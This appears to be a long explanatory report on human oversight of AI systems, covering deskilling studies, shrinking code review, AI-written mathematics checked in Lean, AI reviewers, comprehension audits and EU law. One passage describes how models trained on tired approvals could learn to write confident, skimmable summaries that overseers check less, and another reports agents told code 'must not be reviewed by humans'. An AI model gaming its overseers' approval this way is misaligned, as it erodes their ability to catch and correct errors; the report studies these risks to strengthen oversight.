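A slower decline could be even harder for one person to notice. Suppose the agency's network goes from 10 per cent wrong to 20 per cent wrong, and an officer handles 20 of its results a week. She would see about four errors a week instead of two, if she caught them all. But even at the old error rate, she would get four or more by chance in about 13 weeks out of 100. Someone who counted errors across 2,000 claims would easily see the change, because they would find about 400 errors instead of 200.

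### Doctors who work with and without AI

Researchers can measure skill loss in colonoscopy because doctors can use AI in some examinations and not in others. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an observational study by Budzyń and others (2025) of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors' detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI became routine at their clinics.

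Because the study compared two periods, something other than the AI, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a reason for further research and doesn't establish how large or lasting the loss is.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how often each of 13 Norwegian endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The study covered 5,013 examinations, done before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

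| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its starting rate in an analysis that adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. Budzyń and others measured unaided work while the same doctors were using AI on other patients, so any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using it.

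The Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and others found. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which may have hidden some loss. Three of them did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase.

The officers' skills matter most while the network is in use, and that is when Budzyń and others found the drop in skill. Skills that return after an agency switches its network off are of little help if the agency keeps it running.

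### Developers learning a new library

The agency's new recruits have no old skill to lose, but they may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how AI affects learning in 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on explaining concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

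The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

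The gap was widest on the debugging questions, and debugging is what a person needs to catch a machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they made more errors and had to fix them. They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
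| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so good learners may have asked more questions. Still, the table suggests that a recruit who asks why the rules support the agent's finding could learn much more than one who only approves it.

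The quiz came straight after one short session, so it can't show what months of AI use do to a developer. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, which may have discouraged them from studying the code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the wider difficulty that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use at work cover far more people but don't show whether they are learning. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

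Some evidence points in the other direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it, and concluded that training with AI improved endoscopists' later work. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

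In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's steps stop reading the requests closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Because the agent does the searching and comparing, users also get less practice at weighing evidence, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a finding because it is fluently written or cites sources.

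Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so if they count a tired officer's quick approval as a success, the next version may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Officers would then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this loop. Some of their evidence also comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and reviewing someone else's output may affect people differently.

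Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their evidence that the harm is happening now includes self-reports and an early brain-activity study, which can't show that the harm will last. The Norwegian colonoscopy results also give some support to the objection that people will adapt.

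Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a reader needs the same fading skills to use an explanation, and that no screen design can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. For example, a biased model misled clinicians despite its explanations.

Some people also expect that AI systems will become so well aligned with human intentions that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that safety rules require oversight now. They also argue that training on people's preferences won't remove the need for oversight if people prefer fluent and agreeable outputs that make them less sceptical. Their argument is persuasive for agents that do open-ended work, but weaker for a narrow task that the system almost always gets right, where an officer's corrections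 can do more harm than good.

### Do the remedies work?

Researchers have tested few of the many remedies they have proposed. The best-known is to make people record their own view before they see the AI's, which should stop them from anchoring on its answer. One group in the heart-sound study did this, but according to Neely it did not improve their performance, and in the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Some of that gap may be chance because the study had so few physicians, but the result does not support the remedy.

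Deciding first might still be worthwhile for other reasons. It gives officers regular practice, the effects of which a short experiment can't measure, and it leaves a record of how often they and the system disagree. But it also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operator still made every decision and then had to check the computer's as well.

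Other forms of deliberate friction interrupt the user at important moments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before a serious approval, or offering several options instead of one recommendation. They report no trials of these prompts and cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. If a prompt appeared on every claim, officers would probably learn to click through it. The apartment warning, which did help, appeared only on unusual cases.

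Bainbridge's argument most directly supports practice without the system. She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. According to The Straits Times, airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

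The doctors in the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and others were already doing some examinations with AI and some without, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, mixing the two kinds of work was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better with feedback, which Bainbridge considers essential. For example, an officer could calculate ten awards by hand each month and then see the correct figures. None of these studies compared people who rotated between manual and automated work with people who didn't.

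Mitchell and colleagues suggest that managers can also look for slipping attention by tracking whether officers spend less and less time on each review while approving as many findings as ever. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that officers may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a file open longer without reading it.

A more direct check is to plant known errors and see who catches them. Neely recommends this, as do Mitchell and colleagues, but neither reports a trial of whether it keeps reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Suppose the network is wrong on 5 claims in 500 and the agency plants 20 more errors. Officers would then see errors in almost 5 per cent of claims instead of 1 per cent, and might start overturning correct results. The agency could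 reduce this risk by telling them afterwards which errors it had planted. It would also have to make sure no planted finding stopped a real claimant's payment.

Planted errors measure a team better than an individual. If an officer catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent, too wide a range to justify retraining her. If ten officers together catch 140 out of 200, the range narrows to 63 to 76 per cent. Even then, the agency learns only about the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Bainbridge makes the same point about simulators, which can't reproduce unknown faults, and recommends focusing training on general problem-solving strategies.

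## What can overseers do when no one can check all of a system's work?

Planted errors show how well officers check the claims they open, but once the agent handles enough claims, officers won't have time to open most of them. The agency can then hire more officers or have them check fewer claims. But if the work is beyond what the officers know, hiring more people with the same knowledge won't help.

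### Ten minutes a claim

An officer who spends ten minutes on each finding can review 240 in a 40-hour week without breaks. If the agent produces 500 findings a week, she has 4.8 minutes for each, and adding a second officer would raise that to 9.6. At 5,000 findings a week, the agency would need 21 officers to spend ten minutes on each, and much of the money it saved by automating would go on their salaries.

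The agency could have the officer check only some of the findings. Suppose 50 of the 500 are wrong, and she catches 60 per cent of errors when she spends ten minutes on each finding. A random sample of 240 will contain about 24 wrong findings, and she will catch about 14 of them. To catch as many by skimming all 500 in the same total time, she would have to catch 29 per cent of errors at 4.8 minutes per finding. That is plausible for a wrong name, which is obvious at a glance, but less so for a tax record from the wrong year, which may take her eight minutes to find.

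She will catch more errors if the agency can guess where they are. If a sorting rule puts 40 of the 50 wrong findings among her 240, she will catch 24. But the agency bases such a rule on failures it already knows about, so it should still choose some of her 240 at random.

Random checks also let the agency estimate how often the agent is wrong. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen findings turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 per cent, and that range is about the same whether the agent produced 5,000 findings or 500,000. Checking 100 findings takes about 17 hours. If the officer still misses 40 per cent of errors, though, and finds 10, the sample probably contains about 17. The estimate helps the agency decide whether to keep using the agent, but it doesn't help a claimant whose wrong finding no one checked.

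### What happened to code review

Software companies have already run into this shortage. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues read before anyone merges it into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they did so in ten months. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

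| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did no less work than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the table's percentages apply to those totals, the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

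Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and AI-authored changes did not lead to a burst of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that both measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that is becoming hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited budgets for it.

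Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 in 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to AI developers and to other organisations with AI projects. Where they found no trace of AI use, people still reviewed about 80 per cent of merged pull requests, as they had in 2024. But by June 2026 the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46 per cent of its 2024 level for pull requests without traces of AI, and was at 36 per cent of that level for those with them. Human review was rarest for 42 accounts that merged changes in bulk, falling from about half of their pull requests in 2024 to fewer than 30 per cent by 2026.

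Reviewers can leave fewer comments per line without paying less attention. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code as before, some of it in machine-generated files that few people would comment on however carefully they read. Bodkin and colleagues also detected AI use in only 17 per cent of recent pull requests, which they call a minimum, so the remaining pull requests probably include a lot of AI-written code.

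The companies that build the leading AI systems report much higher shares. According to figures that Bodkin and colleagues collected, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its Claude model had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. OpenAI also reports 80 per cent for its own code, and Google says that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, which engineers then approve. These are the companies' own figures, and someone who writes none of the code may still make the important decisions. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do so without understanding the result.

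### When few people can judge the work

The software company could have restored human review by paying for more reviewers. Mathematicians faced a harder problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, some on questions that have been open for decades. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

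If each of the roughly 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published took one specialist a month to check, the whole set would take about 60 years. Sixty mathematicians could not finish in a year by sharing the work, because only a few people may know enough to judge any one manuscript, and even they may struggle. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he had looked at, which he thought did a better job of citing other authors.

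Experts soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure counts only the errors found so far. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

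### What a machine-checked proof settles

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof as code, and a program tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results that Lean has already checked. If the code passes, the statement in the code is proved, and nobody has to trust the author or follow the argument. The program would reject a proof with the kind of sign error that invalidated the three manuscripts.

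A reader still has to understand what a proved statement means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − 5 is never negative. The proof is valid, but a reader who thinks it is about ordinary subtraction will believe something false. The agency could make the same mistake if it proved by computer that its agent suspends payments only when the benefit rules allow. If the coded rules left out the small payments that the law ignores, the proof would still be valid, but claimants would lose money they were owed. The benefits lawyer could spot the omission by reading the coded rules, without reading the proof.

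In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids, together with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer never checked the argument in the paper.

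A later dispute concerns what OpenAI claimed to have proved. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It gave the 1,147-page argument to five physicists, who withheld it at first and then released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem doesn't accept that form unless the solver also proves further properties. The blog is very hostile to OpenAI, but this objection doesn't depend on finding an error in the code. Lean leaves people to check whether the formal statements match the claims in words, and a follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the physicists' assessments of the Yang–Mills material mostly do this.

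Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important. OpenAI published an earlier batch of ten results, with Lean proofs, in the summer. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### Can testing replace understanding?

Some philosophers argue that people don't need to understand a system if they can test its results. The best-known argument for this is Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors trust such drugs because of evidence that they work. He argues that hospitals should likewise require proof that an AI system is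 accurate and reliable for a particular use, rather than an explanation of how it works.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if a reliable process produced it, though this doesn't settle whether she should act on it. Critics have replied that accuracy in tests doesn't guarantee benefit to patients. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that the benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret the outputs, so a less accurate system that they understand may do more good.

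Some software developers have gone further than London. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck keeping AI from its promised productivity and people who want humans accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

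London's argument works best when somebody can find out the right answer, the future resembles the test, and there are enough tests to reveal rare errors. Meeting the last condition takes a lot of checking. If an agent makes n decisions without an error, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one suspension in 1,000 is wrongful, the agency would need about 3,000 correct suspensions in a row. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one officer twelve and a half weeks, and ten minutes may not be enough to be sure of the right answer.

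The comparison with drugs is also weak because aspirin stays the same, while a provider can replace the agent's model overnight, and then the count has to start again. The agency's claimants change too, for example when a new benefit starts.

The mathematical manuscripts lack the evidence that London asks for. A theorem is not one of thousands of similar cases, so the relevant track record would be how often this model's proofs turn out to be right. To calculate that, mathematicians would need to see the failures as well as the successes. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model did not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Willison (2026), a software developer, had already noticed the same omission in the summer batch. Lean is a good substitute for a track record, but only for results with formal proofs.

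Understanding a model can also help where testing is possible. By reading their electrical-grid models, Rudin's team found errors that a test against the same data would not have exposed.

### Asking another AI to check

Since people can't read all of a system's work, many organisations have an AI system read it for them. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests receiving automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI seem to be doing something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote one, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another researcher said they have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's leading model, to read what another copy has produced.

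An AI reviewer can catch many errors, but it may miss those caused by software it shares with the agent. Suppose the agency adds a reviewer that caught 90 per cent of the agent's errors in a trial. If it does as well in use, only 5 of the 50 wrong findings each week will remain. But suppose 20 of the 50 come from blurred letters, and the reviewer uses the same software as the agent to turn letters into text. It also reads 840 where the payslip shows 340, and it misses all 20. If it catches 27 of the other 30, 23 wrong findings remain. The reviewer is still worth having, because it removes more than half the errors and costs very little. But an agency that trusts the trial figure may stop sampling findings and never discover the 18 additional errors.

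To avoid this, the agency could build the reviewer differently from the agent, for example by giving it the original images and a different text reader. It should also have a person keep checking a random sample of the findings that the reviewer passed. He and colleagues write that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers, so the agency would have to test how well its own reviewer works.

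Sometimes two systems give conflicting answers and the overseer can't tell which is right. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to check one of the headline results among the 722 manuscripts. Its review described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The warning may be sound, or Sol may be a weaker model that failed to follow the proof. Someone who can't judge the proof still needs an expert to decide.

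Bodkin and colleagues accept that AI critiques can help a human reviewer, but argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves that it is adequate. This standard is stricter than the one people apply to each other, because nobody has proved that human review is adequate either. The company in the study by He and colleagues also let AI do much of its reviewing without any measurable fall in quality. The better argument for keeping people involved is that they can't honestly vouch for a result they haven't checked. An officer who approves an overpayment finding because an AI reviewer passed it can say that a second system raised no objection and, if the agency has run the tests, how often that system catches errors of the kinds tested. She can't vouch that the claimant was overpaid, or answer the claimant's questions about the finding, unless she has read the file.

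### Auditing what people understand

For companies that use AI to develop more AI, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for the work instead of checking more output. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, and the team behind it has to explain it without AI help.

The auditors work inside the company for months and follow its projects. They audit contributions, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. A single contribution may include hundreds of pull requests. The auditors can do a fixed number of audits, and may choose a contribution because it is important or new, because its team has not had an audit lately, or because they suspect from the records that nobody read the code. They pick some at random to show the overall trend as well. The team hears about the audit only after the auditors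 have prepared, and the meeting follows too soon for anyone to cram.

The amount that the team has to understand depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

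In the limited tier, nobody has to know more than the industry does, which answers the objection that no one fully understands large neural networks. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. The team explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the team leader says the software leaves it out. A colleague then checks the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore be promoted, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever has been. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every pull request and all the automated tests had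 passed.

In the other example, an engineer can't explain an odd result and wrongly thinks a repeat run has resolved it. He still passes, because he knows what he did and can discuss its weaknesses. A pass therefore shows only that people understand their work, which may still contain mistakes.

If a team fails the audit, it stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A team with a gap in a less critical area passes conditionally and gets a deadline to close it. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The pause stays in place while a review board considers an appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a failure, because people who feared for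 their jobs would have a reason to hide what they don't know.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 45 audits to have a 90 per cent chance. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the auditors always recognise them.

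Audits take a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, not counting the time to learn how the company works. A benefits agency could not spend that long on a single claim, but it might audit each new version of its agent and ask the analyst and the benefits lawyer to explain together how the agent treats small payments. Bodkin and colleagues leave such uses outside AI research to be developed later.

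Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet, and Bodkin and colleagues say their grading rules are immature. Even a pilot might not show whether audits work, because if every team passed, it could be that the teams had good understanding or that the auditors asked easy questions. Bodkin and colleagues also note that few independent organisations have the expertise to carry out the audits, and these depend on AI companies for access, which makes it awkward to fail a client.

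Competition could weaken the audits too. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need, more teams would fail the audits over time, and each failure would delay a release. A company racing its rivals would then be tempted to lower the pass mark, so Bodkin and colleagues would like governments to eventually require the audits and have accredited outsiders carry them out.

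## What do laws require overseers to understand?

Bodkin and colleagues want people to prove that they understand the work they answer for. Some industries already require this, such as nuclear power, where regulators certify what reactor operators know. AI laws mostly require less. Organisations must choose suitable overseers and make it possible for them to understand the system, but they seldom have to test what those overseers have understood.

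The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. It covers systems that "infer" from their input how to generate outputs, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The agency's checklist is therefore probably outside the Act, even if it suspends payments overnight, while the network and the agent are inside it. Both are also high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

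### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that an overseer must be able to do:

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the network scores self-employed claimants badly, and notice if it gets worse |
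| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Know that she may approve a finding only because the agent recommended it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the tools available | Know that a score of 50 is not a 50 per cent chance |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Restore a payment that the agent suspended |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Stop the agent without leaving claimants unpaid |

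Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who must supply the system in a way that makes these things possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". An officer who never learns to read a score does not breach the article. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that it does not specify how much understanding is enough. Knowing only the network's overall error rate could count as knowing its limitations, and so could knowing its error rate for self-employed people in their first year of trading.

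Some of the points are harder to meet than they look. Under point (a), an officer can learn the network's known weaknesses from a test report, but she sees too few results to notice a rising error rate, so the agency needs someone else to monitor the combined results. Point (b) requires only awareness, but clinicians have followed wrong advice even from a system they had heard was unreliable. A provider might try to satisfy point (c) with a chart of Shapley credits, but data scientists often misread such charts.

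Point (e) is harder to apply to a benefits agent than to a factory machine, which is usually safe when it is off. If the agency switches off its agent just after the agent has suspended 300 payments, 300 people stay without income until an officer reopens their files. A safe state would have to include restoring those payments, and the provider would have to build that in.

Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The agency's choice between level 5, where the agent waits for approval, and level 7, where it acts and then informs an officer, therefore matters legally, and level 7 requires stronger safeguards. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives more specific advice in a non-binding guide. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system beforehand. It advises against fully automated action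 with later review, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. For a system that proposes amounts of aid for families, one of the guide's two running examples, it says an official should validate every award.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16 per cent. Two people looking at the same blurred image probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. National or EU law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

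### Instructions, documents and staff

An officer should be able to learn about the network from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. If the provider knows that the network does badly on self-employed claimants, it should tell the agency in these instructions.

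The provider must also prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV. It includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and an assessment of what deployers need in order to interpret the outputs. The documentation is for the authorities that check compliance. The Act gives agencies no general right to see it, so an agency that wants to read the assessment should ask for it in the purchase contract.

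Article 26(2) requires the agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An officer who knows the network and benefits law thoroughly may still lack authority if a manager has to countersign every override. She may lack support if she has 4.8 minutes for a check that takes ten. The Act doesn't define support, so courts may have to decide whether it includes time.

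Article 4 sets a more general duty covering staff who work with any AI system, not only high-risk ones. The 2024 version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that these staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025, and the European Parliament objected. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the compromise in the amending regulation. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, considering their staff's knowledge, experience and training and the context of use. But the article now makes clear that no individual has to reach a specific level.

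The agency could now comply by running a suitable course without requiring anyone to pass it. This duty is weaker than the old one, although the old one did not set a measurable level either. The amendment matters less for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) still requires them to have the necessary competence.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas, the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include access to essential services. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026.

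A provider that lawfully marketed a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without the new obligations until it makes a significant change. As adopted in 2024, the Act also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. An agency that buys its network in 2027 may therefore use it for some time before Article 14 applies, and the provider has a reason to delay redesigning it.

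The Commission wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late. Providers want these standards because a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In December 2025, AESIA listed the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development. AESIA wrote its guide partly to fill this gap and plans to update the guide as standards and Commission guidelines appear.

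### What the claimant can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another EU law, already applies to the agency's tools, including the checklist. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It also gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". That right belongs to the claimant, not to an overseer, but the agency can't explain a decision to her if nobody on its staff understands it.

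The leading case on this right, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone contract that cost 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in 2019 because the judges found that CK could not understand her score from the company's explanation that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

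The company then gave CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

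The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Companies must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For the kind of profiling in this case, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

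A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court held that Austria could not exclude the right in advance for all cases involving trade secrets.

The agency's two-input network shows why the Court's suggestion is useful. A Shapley chart understates what a claimant would gain by disproving a recent move. From the explanation the Court has in mind, she would learn that without the move she would have scored 30 instead of 70 and the agency would not have flagged her claim, so she would know that it is worth proving she never moved.

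This kind of explanation is harder to give for the agent because its findings vary between runs. The agency would have to rerun the claim several times with the corrected payslip and report how often the agent still suspended payment.

An agency can't avoid these duties just by putting an officer's name on the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the body receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If officers approve nearly every suspension that follows a high score, a court may well treat the network's score as the decision.

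### Banks and clinics in the United States

US rules are narrower, and the banking rules are only guidance. In April 2026 three banking regulators replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats complexity as one source of a model's risk and asks banks for "effective challenge", which means that people with the right expertise criticise a model throughout its life. They also need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A benefits officer who can override one claim does not have comparable power to change the model.

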